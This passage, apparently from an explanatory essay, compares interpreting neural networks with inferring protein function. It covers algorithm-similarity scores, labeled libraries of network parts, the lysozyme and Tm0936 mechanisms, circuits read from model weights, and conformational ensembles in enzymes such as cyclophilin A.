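
To compare models A and B, they make a variant of A by altering components that don't affect how it does the task. The variant should still use A's algorithm. They then check whether A's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of B, where two sets of activations count as close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. They repeat this many times, and do the same starting from B. If *p* is the share of comparisons in which a model's own variant is at least as close as the other model, the score is

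congruity = 1 − |2*p* − 1|

If the two algorithms differ, a model's own variant should nearly always be closer to it than the other model is. For example, if the variant is closer 19 times out of 20, the score is 0.1. If the algorithms are the same, the other model should be closer about half the time. The score is 0.9 if the variant is closer 11 times out of 20.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers they built by hand, so they knew which algorithm each one used. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six models, four that sort the list and two that rely on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of models that used the same algorithm scored high, and other pairs scored lower. The sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another and only 0.01 with the counting methods, so the score also reflected broad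 similarities between algorithms.

On the task of completing sentences with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families, but 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models. This agrees with the earlier circuit work. If the result holds up, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one many times larger.

In both experiments, the models that shared an algorithm also shared an origin, so the test might partly be detecting their common background. The 100 variants of each hand-built transformer all derived from it, and the models within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families have the same designers and training data. A more convincing experiment would use models from unrelated families that are known to have arrived at the same algorithm, the network equivalent of convergent evolution.

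The scores are also hard to compare across tasks. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its circuit for identifying parts of speech, the score was 0.48 for tokens of all kinds, higher than the 0.43 for different ways of sorting a list. The test also involves some interpretation, because someone has to find out which components matter for the task before making the variants.

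### What a library of network parts would need

Biologists can transfer labels only because they have large public databases of proteins whose functions are already known. The nearest equivalent for networks is Neuronpedia, a website with more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data. The Midwest center's record suggests that the number of labeled entries is a poor measure of such a collection's value.

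Each entry would need a description that makes sense outside its own model. Protein structures are all described using the same twenty residues and the same units of distance, but the 500th neuron in one model does not correspond to the 500th in another. A usable entry could record how the part responds to a fixed public collection of text and how its output changes the model's predictions. Both are needed because two neurons that fire on the same text may affect the predictions differently, much as two TIM barrels may catalyze different reactions.

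A library would also need something like an E-value. Two networks with 36,864 neurons each have about 1.4 billion possible pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million correlated as strongly as a true match, a search would return about 1,400 false matches. Searching in both directions, as Ward and colleagues did, might remove some of these. To measure the rest, researchers should include in the library look-alikes that turned out to have different functions, and run blind tests like those biologists hold for function prediction.

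An entry should record whether someone established the part's function by experiment in that model or copied the label from a similar part elsewhere, and if it was copied, from which part. Then, if the original label turns out to be wrong, people can find and correct the copies. The entry should also list the model's base model, training data and architecture, since a match between two models fine-tuned from the same base model is a different kind of evidence from a match between unrelated models.

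Given the results so far, it makes sense to start with a few widely used open base models. They have many fine-tuned descendants, whose parts can be matched to the base model's without a search. A carefully tested label on one neuron in a base model would therefore give a reasonable first guess for the same neuron in every descendant.

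## Reading a mechanism from the parts and their arrangement

When a protein doesn't resemble any protein whose function is reliably labeled, biologists can still reason from its atoms. They know from chemistry what a particular group of atoms can do in particular surroundings, so they may be able to infer a mechanism from a structure even if nobody has seen one like it before. Biologists already knew what the enzyme lysozyme did and used its structure to work out how, but for the enzyme Tm0936 they had the structure without knowing the function.

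### How lysozyme cuts a sugar chain

The enzyme lysozyme kills bacteria by cutting the sugar chains in their cell walls. Two sugars, NAG and NAM, alternate along each chain, and lysozyme cuts only the bond after each NAM, counting from one end. In 1965 it became the first enzyme to have its structure solved with X-rays. In *How the structure of lysozyme was actually determined*, Blake, Fenn and colleagues (2006) describe how their team at the Royal Institution in London went from the structure to a mechanism in less than a year.

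The molecule has a deep cleft across one face. To see what binds there, the team added short chains of NAG to the crystals. A chain of three bound in the upper part of the cleft and stayed whole. The chemist John Rupley had found that lysozyme cuts a chain of six NAGs about 30,000 times faster than a chain of three, and that it cuts the six into chains of four and two. David Phillips, a member of the team, therefore used a physical model to extend the chain to six sugars, in positions labelled A to F.

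NAM is bulkier than NAG, and in the model it fitted only at B, D and F. Since lysozyme cuts after a NAM, the cut had to come after B or after D. The three-sugar chain covered A to C without breaking, which left the bond between D and E. A cut there also splits a six-sugar chain into four and two, as Rupley had found.

Two acidic residues, glutamic acid 35 (Glu35) and aspartic acid 52 (Asp52), lie on either side of that bond. Acidic residues usually lose a proton in water and become negatively charged, but they tend to keep it in surroundings that repel water. Glu35 sits in such surroundings, so it probably had a proton to donate. Asp52 sits among polar groups, so it was probably charged.

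Charles Vernon, a chemist who had studied how similar sugars break down without an enzyme, knew that the reaction passes through an intermediate with a positively charged carbon. This suggested a mechanism in which Glu35 gives a proton to the oxygen between sugars D and E, the bond breaks, and the negative charge on Asp52 stabilises the positive carbon until water reacts with it. Sugar D also had to bend to fit into the cleft, and its bent shape makes the positive charge easier to form.

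Rand-Meir and Raftery (1968) noted that there was still little chemical evidence to test this proposal. Daniel Koshland had suggested a rival mechanism in 1953, in which enzymes of this type form a temporary covalent bond with the sugar. In lysozyme, that bond would be to Asp52. Both proposals have the same two residues cutting the same bond, so the structure wasn't enough to choose between them. Blake and colleagues list later experiments in support of the original mechanism, including one that showed sugar D in its bent shape, but a bent sugar fits Koshland's proposal just as well.

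Vocadlo, Davies and colleagues (2001), in *Catalysis by hen egg-white lysozyme proceeds via a covalent intermediate*, settled the question by trapping the intermediate, which normally breaks down faster than it forms and so never builds up. They replaced Glu35, which the breakdown step needs, with a residue that can't do the same job. They also used a sugar with a fluorine atom that comes off easily, so the first step could happen without Glu35, and put another fluorine next to the reacting carbon to slow the breakdown further. The intermediate then had a half-life of 64 hours, long enough to obtain its structure. The electron density shows a clear bond, about 1.4 Å long, between the sugar and Asp52.

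A covalent intermediate formed when only the enzyme was altered, and also when only the sugar was altered. Nobody in that study observed one with the normal enzyme and its natural target, but the simulations in *QM/MM simulations predict a covalent intermediate in the hen egg white lysozyme* predict that one forms there too. EMBL-EBI's enzyme mechanism database entry, *Lysozyme (glycosyl hydrolase 22 family)*, calls the evidence for the covalent intermediate overwhelming.

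The 1960s team was right about the cleft, the bond that breaks, the role of Glu35 and the bent sugar, but wrong about what Asp52 does. A positive charge develops on the carbon only for an instant, while bonds form and break. One objection to a covalent bond between Asp52 and the carbon came from a crystal structure in which Asp52 faced the wrong way and lay 3.2 Å from the carbon. But Vocadlo and colleagues found that Asp52 turns by about 45° during the reaction, and that the carbon moves towards it as the bent sugar relaxes.

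### Predicting what Tm0936 does

The enzyme Tm0936 comes from *Thermotoga maritima*, a bacterium that lives in very hot water. A structural genomics project had solved its structure without finding out what it did. Its sequence most resembled those of a group of enzymes that includes cytosine deaminases, which remove an amino group from cytosine. Hermann, Marti-Arbona and colleagues (2007), in *Structure-based activity prediction for an enzyme of unknown function*, tested the enzyme on 14 compounds related to cytosine, and it acted on none of them.

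Resemblance still helped somewhat. Hermann and colleagues could tell from the fold and a few active-site residues that Tm0936 belonged to the amidohydrolase superfamily, whose roughly 6,000 known members carry out only about 30 reactions. They then had to find out which reaction Tm0936 performs, and on which molecule.

Hermann and colleagues used docking, in which a program places a molecule in the active site in thousands of positions and shapes and scores each one. A close fit and well-matched charges improve the score, and the energy needed to strip water from the molecule worsens it. Docking programs normally use a molecule's ordinary shape, but an enzyme tends to fit its target best partway through the reaction, when the target is in a strained, high-energy form. For example, the flat arrangement of bonds around a carbon in a ring becomes a pyramid when another group attacks the carbon.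 They therefore took 4,207 molecules found in living cells and calculated about 22,500 high-energy forms that amidohydrolase reactions could produce from them.

Nine of the ten best-scoring molecules were relatives of adenine, one of the bases in DNA, and each was in the form it takes while losing an amino group. This suggested that Tm0936 was a deaminase for molecules of this family. The researchers tested four high-scoring molecules they could obtain, plus SAM, which closely resembles SAH but had scored badly.

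| Molecule | Docking rank | Molecules converted per second by one enzyme, at most | Efficiency when the molecule is scarce (M⁻¹s⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAH | 5 | 12.2 | 58,000 |
| MTA | 6 | 7.2 | 140,000 |
| Adenosine | 14 | 2.3 | 9,200 |
| AMP | 80 | Under 0.001 | Not determined |
| SAM | 511 | Under 0.001 | Not determined |

Without an enzyme, adenosine loses its amino group at a rate of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per second, so Tm0936 speeds the reaction up about 13 billion times. AMP was the docking program's one clear mistake, which Hermann and colleagues attribute to its known difficulty with highly charged groups. They then crystallised the enzyme with the product it makes from SAH, and the 2.1 Å structure showed every key contact the docking had predicted.

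The experiment showed what Tm0936 can do in a test tube, but its role in the bacterium is less certain. Another *Thermotoga* enzyme can process the product Tm0936 makes from SAH, which suggests that the two enzymes work in the same pathway, but Hermann and colleagues couldn't rule out that Tm0936's main target in the cell is adenosine. They also say they were lucky that Tm0936 hardly changes shape when it binds its target.

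In *One substrate many enzymes virtual screening uncovers missing genes of carnitine biosynthesis*, Malatesta, Fornasier and colleagues (2024) test more broadly whether chemical rules help. They studied enzymes that use vitamin B6, in which the target attaches to the vitamin's flat ring and the bond closest to a right angle with the ring breaks. The researchers docked 13 molecules into human and mouse enzymes and counted how many of the docked positions put the bond that the reaction breaks at the required angle. Ranking by this count placed an enzyme known to perform the reaction above another enzyme 84% of the time. The next best method, which used binding energy, did so 70% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time.

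The researchers then searched for the unknown enzyme behind one step in making carnitine, a molecule that carries fat into mitochondria. The two top human candidates catalysed the step in the laboratory, but a mouse protein, Tha1, catalysed it more efficiently. Tha1 rose to second place in the ranking when the researchers replaced its AlphaFold model with a structure they had measured themselves. Errors in a predicted structure can therefore distort this kind of inference even when the chemical rule is right.

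### Two neurons that compute the same thing

Interpreters of neural networks have arithmetic where biologists have chemistry. Suppose a network takes in one number, *x*, and adds the outputs of two neurons. Writing ReLU(*z*) for max(0, *z*), it computes

ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

The first neuron passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into 0. The second flips the sign first, so it responds only to negative numbers and makes them positive. Their outputs add up to |*x*|, which is *x* without its sign. One can work this out from the weights alone, without running the network or having seen a similar one.

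Another network might compute

*x* + 2·ReLU(−*x*)

This also equals |*x*|, but the network passes *x* through unchanged, as a residual stream does, and uses a single neuron to correct negative numbers. Given −3, the first network adds 0 and 3, while this one adds −3 and 6. Their weights distinguish them, but no test of their outputs could. The difference also matters if someone edits the networks. Removing the neuron that reads −*x* would make the first network output 0 for −3, and the second output −3.

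Almonacid and colleagues found that unrelated enzymes can differ in the same way. Someone interpreting a network has more information than the lysozyme team had, because the weights specify every step of the calculation, whereas the crystal structure didn't show which bonds form during the reaction. But they can still write a formula that gives the right outputs and misdescribes the steps. For example, because *x* equals ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), they can rewrite the second network's formula as the first's, even though the second network never computes ReLU(*x*).

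The weights also contain information that means nothing. If *c* is any positive number, then

(1/*c*)·ReLU(*cx*) = ReLU(*x*)

Multiplying a neuron's input weights (and its constant *b*) by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 therefore doesn't change the network's output. The neuron's activation becomes ten times larger, but every later layer receives the same input as before. So a large input weight doesn't by itself show that a connection is important. Biologists face a similar but harmless problem, because rotating a protein changes its coordinates but not its chemistry, so they look at distances between atoms. Interpretability researchers can likewise look at the product of a neuron's input and output weights, which rescaling doesn't change.

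### What researchers had read from weights by 2023

Researchers have worked out a few mechanisms in real networks this way. InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that each respond to curves at one orientation. In 2021 Cammarata and colleagues found that the weights into these neurons follow a simple geometrical pattern, in which earlier detectors excite a curve neuron where their preferred lines run along its curve and inhibit it where those lines cross the curve. The team then used this pattern to set the weights of a blank network by hand, and got neurons that responded to curves much as the originals did.

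The same year, Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads function from the weights of small transformers that had attention layers but no MLP layers. They multiplied a head's matrices with the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The product is a table showing, for each pair of tokens, how much attending to one raises the model's prediction of the other. In an induction head, attending to a token usually raises the prediction of that same token, so the head copies. A similar calculation showed how the head's attention is directed. A head in the previous layer has already added information to each position about the token before it, and the induction head attends to positions where that earlier token matches the current one.

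The third case is the clock-style modular addition mentioned earlier. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and stores the sine and cosine of its angle. It then combines them by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

Adding two angles adds the numbers they represent, and the count starts again past the top of the circle. To tell neighbouring answers apart, the network uses several circles, each with a different step size between consecutive numbers.

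Later that year, Zhong and colleagues found that networks of very similar design can learn another algorithm for the same task, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, the point midway between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and doubling that angle gives 8, the right answer. The method fails for 3 and 9 because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, so the network relies on its other circles for such pairs. Both algorithms use circles and get the answers right, so someone who found circles in a second network and assumed that it worked like the first could easily be wrong.

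### A circuit for predicting "her"

More recent work has tried to read mechanisms in models trained on ordinary text. Bushnaq and colleagues used their method, VPD, to divide the weights of a four-layer language model into pieces, then traced two circuits through those pieces. To measure how much one piece directly affects a later one, they multiplied three numbers: how sensitive the later piece is to the earlier one, how active the earlier one is, and how much the earlier one matters on the token in question.

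Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her", as in "The princess lost her crown." The model uses hundreds of pieces even for a prompt this short, so researchers searched for the ones needed for this single prediction and found a circuit of 150. The two strongest direct contributions to "her" come from separate pathways in the circuit.

The first pathway carries information about gender. It starts with two pieces in the MLP of layer 0 (the layers are numbered 0 to 3) that respond to "princess". One of them is active on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, particularly scientific ones. Attention in layer 3 moves the information from "princess" to "lost". The pieces that determine where it attends are active on nearly every token, so the model seems to be using a general mechanism for attending to the previous word. Removing the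 last piece of this pathway from the whole model changes its top prediction to "his".

The second pathway starts at "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Pieces in layer 0 that respond to verbs feed a piece in the layer 2 MLP that also responds to verbs. Its activity depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is strongly active on the first "like", which is a verb, and much less active on the second, which isn't. Its output goes to another piece in the same MLP, which often matters when the model is about to predict a pronoun.

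This explanation seems incomplete. The team could reproduce the prediction with only six pieces, nearly all of them from these two pathways, and the same six also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". But they failed a worst-case test that VPD also uses in training. The test leaves the other pieces partly on, in the most damaging combination found.

| Pieces always kept on | Probability of "her" with the rest off | With the rest partly on at random | With the worst combination found |
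|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Under 0.0005 |

The six pieces push "her" up, but they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. There is a hint of this even without the worst-case test: the six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, so the model must contain something that lowers the probability and that the six-piece account omits. Bushnaq and colleagues think much earlier work on circuits has the same flaw, because researchers usually switched off everything outside the proposed circuit and checked only whether the behaviour survived. The larger circuit is also incomplete, since its worst-case score of 0.443 is below the model's own 0.586.

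The team repeated the analysis on "The prince lost his crown". Of the 150 pieces in the first circuit, 95 reappeared at the same positions, including those that respond to "lost" but not those that represent femaleness. A six-piece version of this circuit had pieces less specific to one gender. When the team ran the princess sentence through those six, the model predicted "his". This suggests that "his" is the default and the model predicts "her" only if something female in the text overrides it.

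### A circuit for closing a bracket

The second circuit completes the mathematical expression "< u , v >". After "v", the model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. To do so, it has to carry information about the opening bracket forward to "v". Bushnaq and colleagues found 158 pieces involved, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar marks.

Layer 1 brings the first information about the opening bracket to "v", partly through attention to recent tokens and partly through a separate mechanism that spreads information forward from formatting marks. This information helps trigger a more specific search in layer 2, which checks earlier tokens for any opening mark, finds the angle bracket, and copies more detail about it. The two layers therefore work partly in series, a little like the two heads behind an induction head. Parts of the MLPs in layers 2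 and 3 then turn this information into a prediction.

The team checked the account by removing pieces from the whole model.

| What the team removed | Probability of the closing angle bracket |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The circuit's layer 1 attention outputs | 0.015 |
| The circuit's layer 2 attention outputs | 0.02 |
| The circuit's layer 3 attention outputs, except one | 0.498 |
| The main layer 2 MLP piece | 0.243 |
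| The main layer 3 MLP piece | 0.158 |
| Both of those MLP pieces | 0.046 |

The model's new predictions are more informative than the fall in probability. Without the layer 2 attention outputs, it still predicted a bracket, but the probability of a round one rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of a square one from 0.015 to 0.075. Layer 2 therefore seems to provide the information about which kind of bracket to close. Removing the one exceptional piece in layer 3 ruins the prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think that piece mainly keeps later activations at their usual size and has little to do with brackets. So a large effect from removing a part is weak evidence that the part has a specific function.

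The circuit also explains some of the model's odder behaviour. The layer 1 search doesn't depend on a comma, and the layer 2 search doesn't seem to either, so the team wondered whether the model would close the bracket straight after "u". The closing bracket is the model's top prediction there, though with a probability of only 0.119.

A simplified version of the circuit needs only 14 pieces and also fails under the worst-case test. In the full version, the team counted eight pieces in layer 1 that read information from the opening bracket, nine in layer 2, and fourteen more that write the layer 2 results at "v". Many of these have overlapping descriptions, such as "left angle brackets" and "left brackets in general". The team couldn't work out what one piece in layer 1 responds to.

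### Whether arithmetic can replace chemistry

A neural network's arithmetic is more exact than a protein's chemistry, but it rules out far fewer functions. A carboxylic acid in an active site can do only a handful of things, the sugar NAM can't fit at position A in lysozyme, and there are about 30 reactions an amidohydrolase might catalyze. A piece of a weight matrix can read from any direction and write to any other, and there is no comparable list of functions it might perform.

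The successful readings relied heavily on knowledge of the task. Researchers knew the geometry of curves, the trigonometry of circles and the rules for brackets, so they could recognise the pattern. The transformers were also trained on narrow tasks or lacked MLP layers, except for the model that Bushnaq and colleagues used. It is much less clear what to look for in a circuit for judging whether an argument is sound.

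The meanings of the pieces also came largely from outside the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues labelled a piece "verb" or "left bracket" by looking at the text on which it was active. Cao and colleagues build this need for data into the way they link pieces. If one piece writes the direction *u* and a later one reads the direction *v*, the score for the link is

(average joint activity on real text) × (*u*·*v*)

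The product *u*·*v* comes from the weights and shows whether the later piece could pick up what the earlier one writes. The other factor shows whether the two are ever in use together. With this score, Cao and colleagues recovered parts of GPT-2's known circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. One piece that detects a repeated name and one that belongs to an induction head both feed a later piece that helps the model avoid the repeated name. The training didn't use the known circuit, but the researchers knew what they hoped to find, so this was an easier test than explaining an unfamiliar behaviour.

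A mechanism also gets harder to read as the number of parts grows. Once we know which ReLU neurons in a layer are on, the rest of the layer's calculation is a weighted sum, which is easy to follow. But two neurons have at most four on-off patterns, while twenty have about a million, and each pattern can have a different sum. In a protein, most residues are too far apart to affect each other directly, so a biochemist can start with the few around the active site. In a transformer, a piece can write to the residual stream and affect any piece in a later layer. The 150 pieces in the pronoun circuit form 11,175 pairs, and an interpreter has no equivalent of physical distance for deciding which pairs to ignore.

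A short explanation can still be good if people know what the omitted parts do. Lysozyme has 129 residues, and the textbook account of its chemistry names two of them. That account would fail a worst-case test as badly as the six-piece circuit, since an enzyme with only those two residues wouldn't work. Biochemists accept the account because they know that most of the other residues hold the cleft in shape or bind the sugar chain. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to explain all the pieces outside the two main pathways, and can say only that most of them probably play some role, such as suppressing other words.

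## Going from one structure to the states that matter

A crystal structure usually shows a protein in its most common shape, but the protein may function in a rarer one. In lysozyme, for example, Asp52 turns during the reaction. Biologists therefore need to know which other shapes a protein takes, and how often, to infer its function. People who interpret neural networks have a similar problem, because the activations from one prompt are only one of the patterns a network can produce.

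### How rare a shape can be

Water molecules constantly jostle a protein, so it keeps moving between shapes. At equilibrium, the Boltzmann formula gives the share of time it spends in each shape *i*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(−*E*ᵢ/*RT*) / *Z*, where *Z* = exp(−*E*₁/*RT*) + exp(−*E*₂/*RT*) + …

*E*ᵢ is the energy of the shape, *T* is the absolute temperature and *R* is a constant. *Z*, called the partition function, makes the shares add up to 1.

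Suppose a protein has two shapes, one 2 kilocalories per mole higher in energy than the other. At room temperature *RT* is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, so the ratio of the higher-energy shape to the lower is exp(−2/0.59), or about 0.034. The higher-energy shape therefore makes up 0.034/1.034, or about 3%, of the molecules. Every further 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes it about ten times rarer. If the protein can bind its target only in the 3% shape, someone who knows only the 97% shape may see no way for it to bind.

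A protein can spend much of its time in shapes that are each rare. Twenty shapes that each lie 2 kilocalories per mole above the lowest-energy shape would together take up about 41% of its time. Wankowicz and Bonomi (2025), in *From Possibility to Precision in Macromolecular Ensemble Prediction*, warn that researchers tend to reduce a protein to a few distinct states, such as "active" and "inactive", and so lose many small variations that also affect its behaviour.

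The formula also suggests why cooled crystals can be misleading. At 100 K, the usual temperature for X-ray work, the 3% shape would account for about 1 in 23,000 molecules. This estimate is rough, because energies change with temperature and a protein can get stuck in a shape as it cools.

### How researchers detect rare shapes

NMR can detect a rare shape because a nucleus usually absorbs at a slightly different frequency in each shape. When molecules switch shape at random during the measurement, their nuclei drift out of step and the signal broadens. Researchers can undo the drift with a train of radio pulses, but only if the pulses come faster than the switching. In relaxation dispersion experiments, they vary the pulse rate ν and watch the extra broadening disappear. If the switching is fast, the broadening is

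*R*ex = (*p*A *p*B Δω² / *k*ex) × [1 − (4ν/*k*ex) tanh(*k*ex/4ν)]

Here *p*A and *p*B are the shares of the two shapes, Δω is the difference in frequency, and *k*ex is the sum of the switching rates in both directions. For a *k*ex of 1,140 per second, pulses at 50 per second leave 82% of the broadening and pulses at 1,000 per second leave 3%, so the curve between them gives *k*ex. The shares are harder to determine because the formula contains them only multiplied by Δω². The experiment also doesn't show what the rare shape looks like, and a nucleus's signal can broaden because a neighbour moved, even if the nucleus itself stayed still.

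Crystallography can supply the missing positions, since every molecule in the crystal contributes to the density map. If a side chain sits somewhere else in a tenth of the molecules, the map should contain a faint second bump there. But the map doesn't show how fast the atoms move between positions. Molecular dynamics could in principle give both the positions and the timing, within the limits of the force field and the computing time. Wankowicz and Bonomi think no single technique can fully determine an ensemble, since several mixtures of shapes can fit the same averaged data equally well.

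### Cyclophilin A

Researchers have combined these methods most thoroughly on cyclophilin A, a human enzyme that acts on other proteins. The bond before the amino acid proline can take two forms, called *cis* and *trans*, which send the protein chain in different directions. Cyclophilin A speeds up switching between them.

Eisenmesser, Millet and colleagues (2005), in *Intrinsic dynamics of an enzyme underlies catalysis*, measured an enzyme's motion with and without its target, a short peptide. They added enough peptide that 95% of the enzyme molecules held one, so nearly all the switching they saw came from working enzymes. The working enzyme switched between two shapes with an exchange rate (*k*ex) of 2,730 per second. The bound peptide flipped between *cis* and *trans* at 2,500 per second, which is the same within error. Without the peptide, much of the enzyme still switched, at 1,140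 per second, and less than 10% of it was in the rarer shape. The enzyme therefore makes much the same movement with or without the peptide.

But matching rates don't show that the movement is needed. Some mutations in the same study made the rarer shape more common but barely changed the enzyme's activity, which was 88% of normal in one case and 108% in another. Replacing the active-site residue Arg55 left the switching rate about the same but reduced activity to around 0.1% of normal.

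Crystallographers had missed the rarer shape. In *Hidden alternate structures of proline isomerase essential for catalysis*, Fraser, Clarkson and colleagues (2009) report that neither 48 superimposed crystal structures of the enzyme nor a new high-resolution (1.2 Å) structure from a frozen crystal showed anything that could explain the NMR results. When they repeated the measurement at 15 °C, faint second positions appeared for several residues running from the active site into the core, including Ser99 and Phe113.

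These bumps were weaker than the level at which crystallographers normally accept a feature, since noise can produce bumps too. But in a test on 402 other structures, such bumps occurred mostly where the chemistry of the side chain would allow it to sit. Bumps caused by noise would not cluster there, so the team had good reason to take them seriously.

To test whether the switching mattered, Fraser and colleagues replaced Ser99, which is more than 14 Å from Arg55, with threonine, a slightly bulkier residue. The mutant, Ser99Thr, spent most of its time in the shape that is rarer in the normal enzyme. It left its common shape about 60 times more slowly than the normal enzyme did, and flipped the bound peptide about 70 times more slowly.

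The two factors agree well, but the absolute rates differ greatly. The normal enzyme flipped the peptide about 13,000 times per second in this experiment, while the free enzyme left its common shape only about 60 times per second. If each flip requires the movement, then binding the peptide must speed the movement up a great deal.

In *Rescue of conformational dynamics in enzyme catalysis by directed evolution*, Otten, Liu and colleagues (2018) then tried to repair the Ser99Thr mutant by making random changes to it and screening about 2,500 variants for activity alone. Apart from variants that restored Ser99, they found two helpful changes, both near the original mutation, and afterwards they measured the motion.

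| Version of the enzyme | Rate of leaving the common shape (per second) | Share in the rarer shape | Efficiency (M⁻¹s⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ser99Thr | 2.3 | 1.2% | 13,000 |
| With Cys115Ser added | 8.2 | 1.9% | 44,000 |
| With Ile97Val added as well | 11.5 | 4.3% | 69,000 |

Efficiency rises almost exactly in proportion to the rate. This is better evidence than the earlier match, because the screen selected for activity and could have found variants that worked in some other way. But there are only three data points, and the best variant recovered only about 2% of the normal enzyme's efficiency of 4.3 million. The normal enzyme's rate is about 60 per second, and its efficiency is about twelve times what the proportion in the table would predict. Stronger binding explains part of the gap. The comparison is also inexact, because the mutant's common shape is the normal enzyme's rare one,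 so the rates are for movements in opposite directions.

The two methods give different estimates of how common the rarer shape is. In the normal enzyme, Phe113 was in its less common position 35% of the time according to room-temperature crystallography, but NMR gave less than 10% for the rarer shape. In the best of the repaired variants, the estimates were about 20% from crystallography and 4% from NMR. Packing in the crystal may favour one shape, or it may be hard to estimate how common a shape is from faint electron density.

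The protein may also have more than two shapes. In *Characterizing and controlling the inherent dynamics of cyclophilin*, Schlegel, Armstrong and colleagues (2009) found several separate switching processes, many of which they could alter with combinations of mutations. *Mapping the conformational landscape of a dynamic enzyme* reports that the alternative positions respond unevenly to temperature, which is hard to explain by one switch that moves everything together.

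Even the target can look different in a crystal. In the crystal structure of cyclophilin A holding the HIV capsid protein, the bond is *trans*. *Mechanism of Action of Cyclophilin A Explored by Metadynamics Simulations* reports that 45% of it was in the *cis* form when measured by NMR. The NMR experiment used a mutant enzyme without Arg55, which may explain the difference, but so may crystal packing or the 200-degree difference in temperature.

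### Adenylate kinase

Adenylate kinase moves a phosphate group from ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, to the related molecule AMP. Two parts of the enzyme close over the molecules like lids, then open to release the products.

Researchers used NMR to compare the enzyme from *E. coli* with the one from *Aquifex aeolicus*, a bacterium that lives in near-boiling water. At room temperature, the lids of the *A. aeolicus* enzyme opened about six times more slowly, which accounted for all of its lower activity. A biochemist could therefore learn about the chemistry from the structure of the closed enzyme, which has everything in place for the reaction, but could not learn what limits the enzyme's speed.

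In *Intrinsic motions along an enzymatic reaction trajectory*, Henzler-Wildman, Thai and colleagues looked for the closed shape in the empty enzyme. Their crystals contained partly closed forms, and simulations suggested that the enzyme reaches these within nanoseconds. NMR and single-molecule fluorescence showed that it also closes fully, but rarely, on a scale of microseconds to milliseconds. As in cyclophilin A, these movements occur before the target binds.

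However, a slow lid can limit how many reactions an enzyme completes per second without affecting how fast the chemical step runs. According to the abstract of a 2021 study of adenylate kinase, reproduced on Proteopedia, large movements matter for binding and release, but their role in the chemical step is uncertain. The study proposes an indirect link, in which very fast motions in the active site affect how easily the lids move.

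### Does motion drive the reaction?

The dispute over the chemical step has centred on dihydrofolate reductase. This enzyme transfers a hydride, a hydrogen atom with an extra electron, from the molecule NADPH to dihydrofolate, which cells need to make DNA.

In 2006 Boehr and colleagues used NMR to study five complexes that the *E. coli* enzyme passes through as it works. Each complex spent a small share of its time in a shape resembling the usual shape of the complex before or after it in the cycle. These rare shapes indicated the enzyme's next step, which no single structure would have done.

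In 2011 Bhabha and colleagues made a version of the enzyme that lacked the millisecond motions in its active site. Its crystal structure was nearly the same as the normal enzyme's, but it transferred hydride about ten times more slowly. They concluded that the motions affect the chemical step.

Arieh Warshel and his colleagues disagreed, arguing that enzymes work mainly by electrostatic preorganisation. When charges shift during a reaction in water, the water molecules have to turn to stabilise them, which takes energy. In an enzyme, the charged and polar groups are already oriented to stabilise the charges. Warshel's team simulated the altered enzyme and attributed its slower reaction to a less favourable arrangement of these groups. In 2012 Loveridge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They replaced the transferred hydrogen with its heavier isotope and measured how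 the effect on the rate varied with temperature. They found no sign that protein motions were coupled to the transfer.

Timing is also evidence against the idea that slow motions drive the reaction. The hydride takes less than a picosecond to cross from one molecule to the other, so a millisecond motion is at least a billion times slower. Any energy in that motion would normally spread through the protein long before it could help the hydride cross.

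This is hard to settle because nobody can change a protein's motion alone. A mutation that slows the switching between shapes may also change how much time the protein spends in each shape and where the charges sit. An average structure nearly identical to the original's doesn't rule this out, because the reaction may happen in a shape that contributes little to the average.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "drive" means. Both sides accept that an enzyme must move to bind its target and release its products, and that it may have to reach an uncommon shape before it can react. For the hydride transfer itself, the electrostatic account seems better supported. Someone inferring an enzyme's function needs the list of shapes under either account, because the arrangement of charges depends on the shape.

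### Proteins with no single shape

Some proteins have no main structure to start from. By common estimates, about a third of the residues in human proteins lie in disordered regions. These regions move among a huge number of shapes of similar energy, so a drawing of any one shape would be nearly meaningless.

Some disordered regions fold when they bind. A short stretch near the end of p53, a protein that helps prevent cancer, becomes a helix with one partner, a flat strand with another and an irregular loop with others. Each of these structures is correct, but no single one fully describes the stretch. Other regions stay disordered even when bound. For example, prothymosin α and histone H1, which carry opposite charges, bind each other very tightly without folding. Biologists therefore infer the functions of such regions mostly from the sequence, by looking for short stretches that known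 partners bind and for patterns of charge.

Ordinary methods can produce a convincing but false structure here. Suppose two hydrogens are 3 Å apart 5% of the time and 20 Å apart the rest of the time. Because the NMR signal between them falls with the sixth power of the distance, the average signal is about what a fixed distance of 4.9 Å would give. A program that uses this distance as a restraint would keep the two atoms close together permanently, although they are far apart 95% of the time.

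### Activations as the states of a network

In a network, each input produces one pattern of activations, so the mix of inputs determines how often each pattern occurs. If *q*(*x*) is the share of input *x* in the mix, and *f*(*x*) is what a part contributes on that input, the part's average contribution is

Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

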